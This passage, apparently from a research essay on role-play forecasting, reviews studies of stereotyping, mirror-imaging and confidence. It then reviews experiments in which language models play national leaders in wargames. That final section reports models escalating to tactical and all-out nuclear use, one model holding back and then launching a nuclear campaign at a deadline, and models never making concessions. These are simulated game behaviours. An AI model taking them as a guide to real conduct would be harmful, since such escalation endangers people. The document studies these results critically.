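| Vaccine supporter writing as opponent | 54% | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Vaccine opponent writing as supporter | 54% | 5.21 | 5.96 |
| Leave voter writing as Remain voter | 64% | 4.88 | 5.12 |
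| Remain voter writing as Leave voter | 66% | 4.97 | 5.23 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, imitations were rated slightly lower than real arguments in every row, and the gap was largest for vaccines. The pass rates are harder to interpret because many real arguments would also have failed. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the results show surprising success or failure.

Brand and colleagues also edited the arguments before anyone rated them. Some participants had mocked their opponents, for example by calling them idiots who think a vaccine will make them magnetic. The researchers removed the insults and put everything into the first person so that raters couldn't identify the writer by tone. But nobody edits what players say in a game, and contempt for a character can make a portrayal inaccurate.

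However, Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did a poor job of pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. How well people do may depend on the subject of the dispute or the kind of text they have to write.

The questionnaires and the writing tests seem to disagree because they measure different skills. To write a convincing paragraph as a Republican, a Democrat has to know which positions Republicans take, but not how strongly they hold them. People misjudge that strength in the questionnaires. A player in a role-play needs to know both. Someone playing a Republican president may correctly expect him to be suspicious of an AI treaty with China, but overestimate that suspicion and reject the treaty when a real president would have asked for better terms.

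Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into a game to reduce hostility. They had 203 people debate or write for their own side or the opposing one, and those who took the opposing side disliked their opponents less afterwards. The researchers measured the players' feelings, but not whether the players had become better at predicting what their opponents would do.

### Foreign governments and the danger of mirror-imaging

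Mirror-imaging leads people to portray the other side as too similar to themselves, rather than too different, as they do when they exaggerate.

On 19 September 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba. They saw that the missiles would give Moscow a military advantage but thought it would not take the risk. Soviet ships were already delivering the missiles, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. Critics say the analysts weighed the risk as they would have in Khrushchev's place. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office responsible for the estimate, replied that Khrushchev was the one who had blundered, by misjudging how Washington would respond.

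If the analysts were mirror-imaging, a player who understood Khrushchev better might have sent the missiles. But the analysts had also relied on Moscow's past behavior, which a careful player would have studied too. And if Kent was right that Khrushchev made a mistake, a player who reasoned sensibly about Soviet interests would not have sent the missiles, and the forecast would have been wrong.

Mirror-imaging is a danger in portraying foreigners, but experts also err by stereotyping. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared what American foreign policy elites believed about public opinion with what the public said. It used 24 questions from seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, with 4,852 members of the elite and 13,687 of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this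 mostly to stereotypes about the public and less to projection, or assuming that others share your views.

American state politicians made a similar mistake. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Projection alone can't explain this, since Democrats who projected their own views would have overestimated support for liberal policies.

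These studies concern people judging their compatriots, so they can't show which error is more common when an American plays China. A player could easily make both. He might assume that Chinese officials define an autonomous weapon as he does, which would be mirror-imaging, and that Tencent does whatever Beijing wants, which may be a stereotype. Warning players about one error may encourage the other. A player told that Chinese officials don't think like American ones may exaggerate the differences.

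None of these studies had people of different nationalities play the same government, which would be the most direct test. Suppose a designer runs one crisis twenty times, with Americans playing China in ten sessions and Chinese people playing it in the other ten. If the Americans blockade Taiwan in six sessions and the Chinese players in two, nationality probably matters, but the designer still wouldn't know which group was closer to the real leadership. Chinese players would have the advantage of language and experience, but they might be reluctant to portray their government as an aggressor, particularly if officials could learn what they had said.

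Having both groups play the United States would also help. If the Chinese players were more cautious in that role too, their restraint as China might come from how they approach games or crises in general, and would be weaker evidence that they know how Beijing would act.

### Whether the player's rank matters

Students and analysts often play presidents and generals because few real ones are available. This is more likely to distort a game if people in power respond to a situation differently from everyone else.

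The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In such an experiment, half of the participants might read that an ally has asked for help and half that it hasn't, and the researchers measure how much the request changes support for sending troops. Kertzer compared the size of these effects among elites and the public. After correcting for the large number of tests, he found a statistically significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%.

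Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a problem with using this result to justify casting students as generals. They left out 23 of the comparisons, some because the subject wasn't political, and checked how often the remaining 139 experimental changes had a clear effect. Only 28 clearly affected the public and 30 the elites. If neither group reacts to the ally's request, perhaps because participants were barely paying attention, we can't tell from the experiment whether the groups would react differently to something that mattered to them.

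When Guntermann and Lenz looked only at changes that had clearly affected the public, elites and the public differed in 12 of 28 cases (43%). For changes that had clearly affected elites, the two groups differed in 19 of 30 (63%). These percentages are probably too high as general estimates, because selecting cases with a strong effect in one group also tends to select cases where chance made the groups look different. But they are consistent with rank mattering much more than the 12% figure suggests.

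The evidence on attitudes is firmer. Kertzer compared elite and public answers to 1,504 matched foreign policy questions asked between 1975 and 2018, and found that the two groups' opinions became much more similar once he adjusted for demographic characteristics. After the adjustment, the correlations (where 1 would be a perfect match in the pattern of answers) ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 depending on the year, up from as low as 0.38. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 in different data, from the control groups of experiments.

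This suggests that some of the gap between a student and a minister comes from who they are rather than from holding office. A designer who can't recruit ministers might do better with players who resemble them in background. But the two groups can disagree even if the correlation between them is high. If elites were 20 percentage points more willing than the public to use force in every situation, the correlation would still be perfect, and a game played by the public would contain too few wars.

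Games have also produced some evidence. RAND's officials and analysts gave broadly similar advice, and Green and Armstrong found little sign that it matters whether experts or novices play the roles. But like Kertzer's experiments, these comparisons mostly show how people respond when they imagine themselves in a situation. They don't test whether a general is better than a student at portraying a foreign leader whose aims neither shares.

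### What might improve a portrayal

Designers who worry that a foreign role will be played inaccurately can give it to someone from that country, consult a specialist, or write a more detailed brief. The studies of domestic politics offer indirect evidence on each of these options.

Ahler and Sood's results suggest that insiders make portrayals somewhat more accurate. Each party's supporters made smaller errors about that party than their opponents did. But liberals described liberals less accurately than conservatives did, so a Chinese player on the China team could still produce a caricature. Two or three Chinese nationals with different backgrounds would be safer, because they could correct one another.

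Specialists know more facts, but the foreign policy elites who misread the American public were specialists too. Pereira and Öhberg argue in *The Expertise Paradox* that expertise can itself distort how politicians see voters, because politicians who know a subject well become surer of their own position and may discount opinions they disagree with. A China specialist with a firm theory of what Beijing should want might make the same mistake. Such a specialist would probably be more useful for checking what the Chinese government can do and which office decides than for predicting what it will choose.

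Whether fuller briefs help depends on what they contain. After Ahler and Sood told partisans the true make-up of the other party, the partisans saw its supporters as less extreme. General reading seems to help less. Brand and colleagues expected people who researched a dispute or often discussed it with opponents to write better imitations, but found no evidence that they did. On veganism, people who researched and discussed the subject more were less likely to pass under a stricter standard, which required real supporters to agree clearly with an argument. So a brief should contain facts that contradict what players are likely to assume, because more background alone might only give them material to support those assumptions.

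None of these studies tested whether a correction improves predictions of what the other side will decide. A designer could test this by giving half of the groups a brief that includes the correction and the other half an ordinary brief, using a dispute that will soon end in a real decision.

### From a group's average to one leader's decision

A player who knew a group perfectly would still be uncertain about its leader, because members of a group differ. In the questionnaire on morality, real conservatives rated the relevance of harm at 3.43 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so individual answers were commonly about a point above or below the average. Participants who answered as a typical conservative gave an average rating of 2.46, which is 0.97 too low, an error about as large as that standard deviation.

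Suppose a player uses 2.46 to predict the answer of a conservative picked at random. His typical error is √(0.97² + 0.95²), or about 1.36 points, which combines his 0.97-point mistake about the group's average with the 0.95-point variation within the group. If he learns the true average and predicts 3.43, his typical error falls to 0.95. Removing the stereotype would therefore cut his error by only about 30%, because individual conservatives' answers still vary around the average.

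Portraying a president differs from portraying a randomly chosen conservative in two ways. Party leaders tend to be more partisan than their voters, so an image that exaggerates how partisan the voters are may be closer to the truth about the leaders. A real president also has a record of speeches, appointments and past decisions, and a player who knows that record has much better information than any average of voters would provide.

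In Intelligence Rising, however, a player who takes over as president after an election may know little about the new president except her party. She has no record, so he has to base the character on his picture of Republicans or Democrats. The experiments on stereotypes apply most directly to this kind of portrayal. They suggest that he will get the direction of a policy change right but make the change too large. Other players are likely to share his picture, since liberals, moderates and conservatives all exaggerated the gap between the parties. Even if ten players in a row abandon the treaty, they may all be making the same mistake.

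For a party leadership, the average view of the people who decide matters more, because several of them have to agree and unusual views partly cancel out. A survey of the Chinese public would reveal little about a few senior officials in Beijing whom the party has selected over decades. Graham and colleagues could measure how accurately people pictured American liberals and conservatives, but a designer can't do the same for those officials, because they don't answer foreign researchers' questionnaires.

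## Whether confident players are accurate players

When there is no real decision to compare with a portrayal, a facilitator may have little to judge it by except how confident the player seems. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising couldn't tell whether a player's confidence was a good guide to accuracy. Psychologists have studied a related problem by asking people to predict what someone else thinks or feels, and to estimate how many of their predictions are right. In these experiments, people who were more confident were barely more accurate than the others, and people were often far too confident about someone they knew well.

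### Three questions about confidence

A facilitator might want to know whether players are overconfident on average, whether more confident players are more accurate, or whether each player is more accurate in roles they feel more confident playing. These questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows.

A player predicts 20 decisions by the US government and 20 by the Chinese government. For each decision, he chooses from a list of possible actions and states how likely he is to be right. A few months later, both governments have made their decisions, and 11 of his predictions for each government were right.

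| Role | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 11 of 20 | 55% | 80% | +25 points |
| Chinese government | 11 of 20 | 55% | 50% | −5 points |

His calibration, meaning how closely his confidence matches the share of his predictions that prove right, is poor for the United States and good for China. He is 30 points more confident about the United States but no more accurate, so his confidence can't be used to tell which role he would play better. Averaged across the two roles, his confidence is 65% and his accuracy is 55%, which makes him look mildly overconfident and hides the difference in calibration between the roles.

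Suppose instead that he gets 12 right for the United States and 6 for China, or 60% and 30%. He is now overconfident by 20 points in both roles, which is worse on average than before. But he is more confident about the government he understands better. Neither version shows whether he is more accurate than a less confident player, because that requires comparing him with other players.

Twenty predictions per role are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. With 11 correct out of 20, his long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

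### Imagining oneself as someone else

Players usually prepare for a role by trying to see the world as that person would. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), report 25 experiments on whether this makes people better at judging others. When the researchers described some of the tests to 336 people online, 68% predicted that participants would do better if they imagined the other person's perspective.

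In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or posture, guessed what someone felt from a photograph of only the eyes, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. In most of the remaining experiments, they predicted how a romantic partner or someone they had just met would rate films, jokes, works of art, activities or opinions. The researchers told some participants to imagine being the other person and let a control group use any method.

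In the tests with strangers' pictures and videos, people who received the instruction took longer and reported trying harder to adopt the other person's perspective. The instruction also made people less likely to assume that others knew what they knew. In one test, a girl leaves her violin in a box, and her sister moves it to another box while the girl is out. Participants estimated how likely the girl was to look first in the new box, although she couldn't have known about the move. In one run, the control group's estimates averaged 39%, and those of people told to imagine being the girl averaged 28%.

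But the instruction didn't make people more accurate. Across all 25 experiments, it lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one test of 24 faces, for example, the control group identified 19.1 emotions on average and the instructed group 17.9. Few of the individual experiments showed a clear loss, and in one of the three tests with smiles the instructed group did better. So the results are stronger evidence that the instruction doesn't help than that it does harm.

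Less mirror-imaging should improve a prediction only if the other person thinks differently. In an experiment by Hoch that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them. A player who stops assuming that Beijing reasons as he does still needs accurate information about how it reasons.

People told to imagine being a stranger in a picture or video expected slightly fewer correct answers than the control group did. The instruction had no clear effect on confidence when the person to imagine was a partner or someone the participant had met.

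The control groups were also predicting what other people thought, and many of their members may have imagined being the other person without being told to. The experiments therefore test whether the instruction to do so helps, not whether thinking about other people helps. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective taking might still prompt a politician to use knowledge of voters that he would otherwise ignore. It might likewise help a player who would otherwise just try to win.

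### How closely confidence follows accuracy

In one of the experiments, members of couples predicted how their partners, and strangers from other couples, would respond to 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's exact answer on a seven-point scale. People given no special instructions thought they had predicted an average of 13.4 of their partner's answers correctly, but the actual average was 4.6. For strangers, they thought they had predicted 8.3 correctly, but the actual average was 3.4.

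People were both more confident and more accurate about the person they knew better. But the couples had been together for about 11 years on average, and this familiarity raised the number of answers they thought they had right by five and the number they actually had right by only about one. If the same holds for governments, an American may portray the US government somewhat better than the Chinese government, but by much less than he thinks.

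The overconfidence is partly due to strict scoring, which counted a prediction of 6 as wrong when the partner chose 7. Familiarity doesn't fully explain it either. People who watched ten videos of strangers, half of whom were lying, thought they had judged 6.4 correctly but had judged 4.9 correctly, no better than chance. On the tests of faces, where most answers were right, people were slightly underconfident. Overconfidence may therefore be worst on hard tasks, and experts' low scores in Green's studies suggest that predicting decisions in a conflict is hard.

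Confident people were only slightly more accurate than others. In the experiments with partners and people they had met, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.10 and 0.14, depending on the measure of accuracy. With a correlation of 0.14 and normally distributed scores, if you picked two participants at random and bet that the more confident one was more accurate, you would win about 54% of the time.

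People also know little about their general ability to understand others. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants, who rated how well they recognise what others think and feel and also took tests of this skill. The ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in test performance, a correlation of about 0.1. A designer would therefore gain almost nothing by giving the hardest role to the player who claims to be best at reading people. A player's confidence in one particular role might be more informative than these ratings of a general skill.

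A person's confidence can help show which of their judgements are right, even if confident people are no more accurate than others. In *Seeing Through Each Other's Hearts*, 143 people made judgements about other people's heart rates and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who were more confident overall were no more accurate. But the average participant was slightly more confident after correct answers than after wrong ones (4.4 versus 4.1), and the people who scored best showed the largest difference.

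Together with the couples' predictions, this suggests that a player's feeling that he understands one role better than another is only weak evidence that he does. Neither experiment involved governments or companies, and results involving heart rates may not apply to predicting a decision about Taiwan.

### Asking the other person

Eyal and colleagues also tested a more direct method, asking the other person, which they call perspective getting. They recruited 104 couples and had one partner predict the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. Some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about half or all of the statements. Those who asked heard the answers in their partner's own words and still had to convert them into points on the scale.

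| What the predictor did first | Answers they thought they had right | Answers they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| Imagined a day as their partner | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 13.5 | 6.4 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Asked about every statement | 14.8 | 8.6 |

Asking about everything nearly doubled the number of correct answers, from 4.9 to 8.6, but the number people thought they had right rose by only about two. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, people who had just heard the answers didn't differ significantly from people who had guessed them. Accuracy improved only on the statements the couple had discussed, which the researchers had chosen to be unrelated to one another. A conversation with a former Chinese official about export controls may therefore do little to make a player's decisions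 about Taiwan more accurate, unless the same considerations drive both.

People often don't ask others what they think, even when they can. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three studies in which participants could question the person whose answers they were predicting. In the third, 80 people predicted a friend's responses to 21 opinion statements and had five minutes alone with that friend on a video call. The researchers had told them that asking was one possible strategy. Only ten asked about every statement, and 24 asked about none. The more statements people asked about, the smaller their errors.

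Before the call, the predictors estimated how many answers they would get right. Those with higher estimates asked about fewer statements, although the correlation was weak (−0.22). One predictor told a friend, "No, I don't want to know. I will answer it for you." Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, so the more confident predictors had no good reason to ask less.

This fits the idea that confidence keeps people from asking, but a correlation can't prove it. Close friends may ask less because they know more, which the researchers suggest could explain why confident predictors were no less accurate despite asking less. Some participants may also have felt that asking was cheating. Half of the predictors were told that research had found asking to be the best strategy. They asked about an average of 10.3 statements, compared with 7.2 for the others, but the difference could have been due to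 chance.

Asking doesn't always help, either. In the first study, people predicted how happy a stranger would be with various divisions of money. The 12 of 46 who asked were no more accurate than the others, perhaps because people's own reactions were a good guide. When the subject is a government, the person who answers may lie or may not know what his colleagues would decide.

A designer who wants players to consult a China specialist should make the consultation a required part of the game, because the players who most need correcting may feel no need to ask.

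### Facing the same situation

Another way to predict someone's reaction is to experience what they are reacting to. Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, ran five experiments in which people estimated how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures. They could either watch the stranger's facial expressions or look at the pictures themselves. They were substantially more accurate when they looked at the pictures, and they overestimated how accurate they were when they watched the face.

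Zhou, Majka and Epley traced the misplaced confidence to two errors. People overestimated how much faces reveal, and they underestimated how similarly different people react to the same thing. Even when judging themselves, participants greatly overestimated how much recordings of their own faces would reveal and underestimated how much they would learn from being in their own past situation again, according to Medical Xpress (2017). They tried both methods but still didn't learn which one worked better.

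Other research has found similar errors. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks facilitate discrimination of genuine and fake smiles*, report that masks make it easier to tell a real smile from a fake one, although people believe the opposite. Epley and Eyal (2019), reviewing research on how people judge other minds in *Through a looking glass darkly*, conclude that people seem largely unable to tell when their method is effective. Players may therefore gain confidence from reading a long brief or working out a leader's psychological profile, even if neither makes their portrayal more accurate.

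### Why acting out a dispute can still work

Role-play can forecast well, as it did in Green's experiments, even if imagining oneself as someone else doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who only imagines being a union negotiator has to work out what she would think from what he already knows. A player in her role receives an offer, makes a demand, hears it refused and has to decide what to do before time runs out, and what he does is the forecast. He doesn't need special insight into the negotiator's mind, as long as he reacts to the situation roughly as she would.

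One of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, itself a role-play, supports this distinction. 101 MBA students worked in pairs, with one playing a partner in a firm and the other a manager who hoped for promotion. After ten minutes of reading and a 20-minute appraisal meeting, each student estimated how likely the other thought the promotion was. The estimates were off by an average of 21 or 22 percentage points, depending on the role. Students told to take the other's perspective were off by 25 or 28 points, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

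People can argue face to face in their roles and still misjudge what the other side believes. The forecast may still be accurate, because real negotiators misjudge each other too. Players could reach the same deadlock as the real parties because they misunderstood one another in the same way.

Researchers have tested three parts of this explanation, but only in separate experiments: that imagining being someone else adds little accuracy, that sharing a person's situation helps predict their emotions, and that acting out a conflict helps forecast its outcome. None of these experiments shows that role-play works for the same reason that looking at the pictures did.

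A test would have to separate the effect of facing the situation from the effect of facing a live opponent. One group could imagine a past dispute from each side's position and predict its outcome. A second could play one party and respond, one at a time, to the offers and threats the real opponent made. A third could play both parties face to face, as Green's students did. If the second group did as well as the third, facing the situation would probably explain most of the gain in accuracy. If only the third group did well, the live exchange would matter more.

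The explanation also depends on people reacting alike. The same pictures probably please or disgust most people, and a student can feel much of what a nurse feels when management offers her less than her colleagues got. A student playing China's leader may face the same American ultimatum, but he hasn't spent decades rising through the Communist Party and won't be responsible for a war if he misjudges it. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a sighted person walking around blindfolded, which poorly simulates lifelong blindness. There is even less reason to expect a person's reactions to match those of an AI system they are playing.

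If players are accurate mainly because they react as the real actor would, their confidence may be a particularly poor guide to their accuracy. A player who feels lost in the role of a Chinese minister might still respond to a blockade as the minister would, while one who has studied the minister for years might override a natural reaction with a mistaken theory. Western players' discomfort in Chinese roles and ease in American ones aren't good evidence of how accurately they portray either country.

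### Recording and scoring confidence in an AI game

As of October 2026, no published AI game seems to have recorded how confident its players were and scored that confidence against real decisions. A designer could do this without changing the game. Before assigning roles, she would ask all the players how confident they would be in each role. Everyone would then predict the same 20 decisions by the US government and the same 20 by the Chinese government over the next few months, such as whether to tighten a particular export rule. For each decision, players would choose an outcome from a list and give the percentage chance that they are right.

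Asking players to state their confidence as a single percentage is probably better than asking for anything more elaborate. In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences. Having people first assign a probability to every possible outcome usually made them more overconfident, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence.

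Once the governments have decided, the designer can compare each player's average confidence with the share of his predictions that were right. Forecasters often use the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the player in the earlier example had given exactly 80% for every American decision and 50% for every Chinese one. His scores would be:

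- United States: (11 × 0.2² + 9 × 0.8²) ÷ 20 = 0.31
- China: (11 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5²) ÷ 20 = 0.25

He scores better on China even though he was right equally often, because he was more realistic about his chances. A designer who published only the Brier scores might lead readers to think he understood China better, so she should also publish his accuracy and confidence separately.

American decisions may also be easier for everyone to predict than Chinese ones. The designer can allow for this by comparing players with one another. Suppose Ana is 30 points more confident about the United States than about China, and Ben is only 5 points more confident. If their confidence tracks their accuracy, Ana should be more accurate about the United States than about China by a wider margin than Ben is. Both answered the same questions, so harder questions about China can't explain a difference between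 their margins. The designer would need many players to see a pattern, and also many decisions, because most players would get the same surprising Chinese decision wrong.

These predictions would test what players know about a government, not how they act under pressure from other teams. To test the portrayal, the designer could have players act out a current dispute and estimate, before and after the session, how likely their decision is to match the real one. She could then compare the two estimates to see whether playing the role made players more confident, and check the real decision to see whether that confidence was justified. She would need to repeat this with a dozen or more disputes to tell whether the confident groups were right more often.

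## Language models as players

A designer who follows Armstrong's advice to run about ten sessions has to recruit ten groups of people. Language models can play a game hundreds of times in a day, and university researchers and the CIA have tried them in crisis games. But running more sessions only gives a more precise estimate of how a model plays a role. If the model wrongly portrays how the Chinese government makes decisions, it will probably repeat the mistake in every session.

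### How designers set up a model player

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model's brief described the leader it would play. President Alpha is young, intellectual and cautious, and worries about looking weak. Premier Beta is cunning, unpredictable and willing to take risks. The brief also listed each side's forces and gave an intelligence assessment of the rival, and a scenario explained what was at stake.

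In each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Its record of earlier turns gave most weight to recent events but kept major betrayals prominent. The program that acted as facilitator shifted territory towards whichever side had escalated further, ended the game when one side was five points ahead, and sometimes replaced an action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

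Other designers let the model write its moves in its own words. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a platform called Snow Globe for such open-ended games and has tested it with the CIA. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models can play allies or opponents, introduce new events and rule on the results. This saves work but removes a check, because a model that both plays China and decides what China's moves achieve can make the same mistake about China in both roles.

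A fixed list of actions makes results easier to count, but it may leave out what the model would have done without one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added "None of the above" to a sample of multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy, and models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled a listed option with conditions attached. On arms control, where the only listed choices were to cooperate or not, all 14 responses that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation, which a forecast based on the original list would have missed.

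### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an off-the-shelf model play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model as ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, with an escort from its Northern Fleet. NATO has to decide whether this is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

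The game had five turns. In each, the NATO players had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. The model received the same scenario information and had to make a single decision for Russia, which could combine several actions. A facilitator checked its moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

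The institute's prompt, the written instructions for the model, described Russia as a group of institutions with different weights. Putin's regime had the greatest weight, and the others included the defence and foreign ministries and two intelligence services, the FSB and the SVR. During play, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if diplomatic backlash grew. Wolfe doesn't give the starting weights, so outsiders can't tell how much difference 0.1 should have made.

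The prompt also included an escalation penalty, which was the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Averaging can hide a serious danger. Suppose an action scores 0.9 for the risk of retaliation and 0.15 for each of the other two. Its penalty is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15) ÷ 3, or 0.4. An action that scores 0.4 on all three has the same penalty, although the Kremlin might regard a near-certain clash with NATO very differently. (These scores are invented.)

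The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged the model's play and found its tendency toward ambiguity and deniability realistic. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, for example, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that presented the inspection as aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

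Expert reviewers also thought the model's Russia was too sensible. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never had Putin approach another leader privately, and never overreacted. The reviewers said that real Russian leaders often treat escalation as a game of chicken, swing between restraint and sharp overreaction, and see hostility even in well-meant Western actions. The model instead raised the pressure step by step, sometimes with little connection to what NATO had done. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no clear Russian aim.

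Other criticisms concerned facts and institutions. The model justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime treaty, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Its plans never suffered from the corruption, supply problems and bad communication that hamper real Russian operations. The prompt had left out the GRU, the military intelligence agency that runs many of Russia's more aggressive covert operations.

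Wolfe suggests that the model was cautious because the penalty rewarded caution and because the text language models learn from inclines them towards reasoned, consensus-style answers. The prompt also gave Putin's regime the greatest weight without describing how Putin takes risks. A single game can't separate these causes, but the institute could run the same scenario with and without the penalty, and with and without a profile of Putin. If the model stayed cautious in every version, its caution would come more from the model than from the prompt.

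Wolfe proposes giving future models a leadership profile and triggers, such as a greater appetite for risk after a humiliation. The same reviewers would probably like the resulting portrayal, because the triggers come from their criticisms. But the model would then be playing Putin according to their theory of him, and if that theory is wrong, the portrayal would be more convincing but no more accurate.

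All of these judgements are plausibility ratings. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so we can't tell from the game whether a Russia specialist would have done better. The attachés also praised the model partly because its moves forced hard choices on them, but Moscow might not make a move that is awkward for NATO.

### A comparison with national security experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players in a wargame about American decisions. The human players were 214 people from academia, intelligence, the armed forces and government, in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game separately. All three models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but few later studies compare models with so many experts.

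Teams of players advised the US president in a crisis set in 2026, in which many Chinese maritime militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. In the second move, the teams chose a response. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21 actions, ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

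| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by humans | Aggressive in the second move after de-escalating in the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |
| Human teams | – | 65% |

"About as often" here means the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 48 human teams, the models could have differed somewhat on those actions too without the test detecting it.

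Both the models and the humans changed their second move according to whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets, and all three models favoured expanding arms production after the misfire more often than the experts did. The briefing told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order, but adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

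A single model wrote the whole conversation among a team's six members. The characters made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the characters must argue before agreeing didn't help, and neither did changing the characters. Teams of "strict pacifists" and teams of "aggressive sociopaths" chose actions at rates that didn't differ significantly.

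This is a serious fault in a player, since designers use role briefs to make different characters behave differently. The shallow discussion matters too. In the Upjohn board and mock jury experiments, groups reached decisions that their members' individual opinions would not have predicted, which is unlikely to happen in a script where everyone agrees.

The experts, however, were only playing the president's advisers. A model that agrees with them resembles expert role-players, but a real National Security Council might act differently from both. The study also did not test how well models portray the Chinese government, because everyone played the American side.

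*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) updates the comparison with six newer models and human results from four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to the humans' at first but diverged in later rounds, and their explanations included little reasoning about an opponent's hostile intentions. If this pattern is general, models are better stand-ins for human players in early rounds than in later ones.

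### Newer models in nuclear crises

Payne's models reasoned about their opponents at length, perhaps because his prompts asked for an assessment of the opponent every turn. He ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one for each model against a copy of itself. Twelve games had a deadline, when the side that was behind would lose. The win counts in the table exclude the games between copies.

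| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against another model, but with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, ordered a large nuclear campaign, which the program's accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. Past behaviour misled Gemini once the situation changed, and it might mislead someone forecasting a government in the same way.

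The results depended heavily on which model played a role. In one scenario about protecting an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne had each model play both leaders and found that it kept its characteristic style in either role. He uses this to answer the objection that the Cold War briefs dictated the results. But the finding is also a problem for role-play forecasts, because it means the choice of model can influence a leader's decisions more than the description of the leader does.

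In about 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring, under which the side that escalated further gained territory and the side that fell too far behind lost the game. A real leader who makes a concession still has a country to govern. A player under Payne's rules would have had little reason to make a concession like Khrushchev's withdrawal of his missiles from Cuba.

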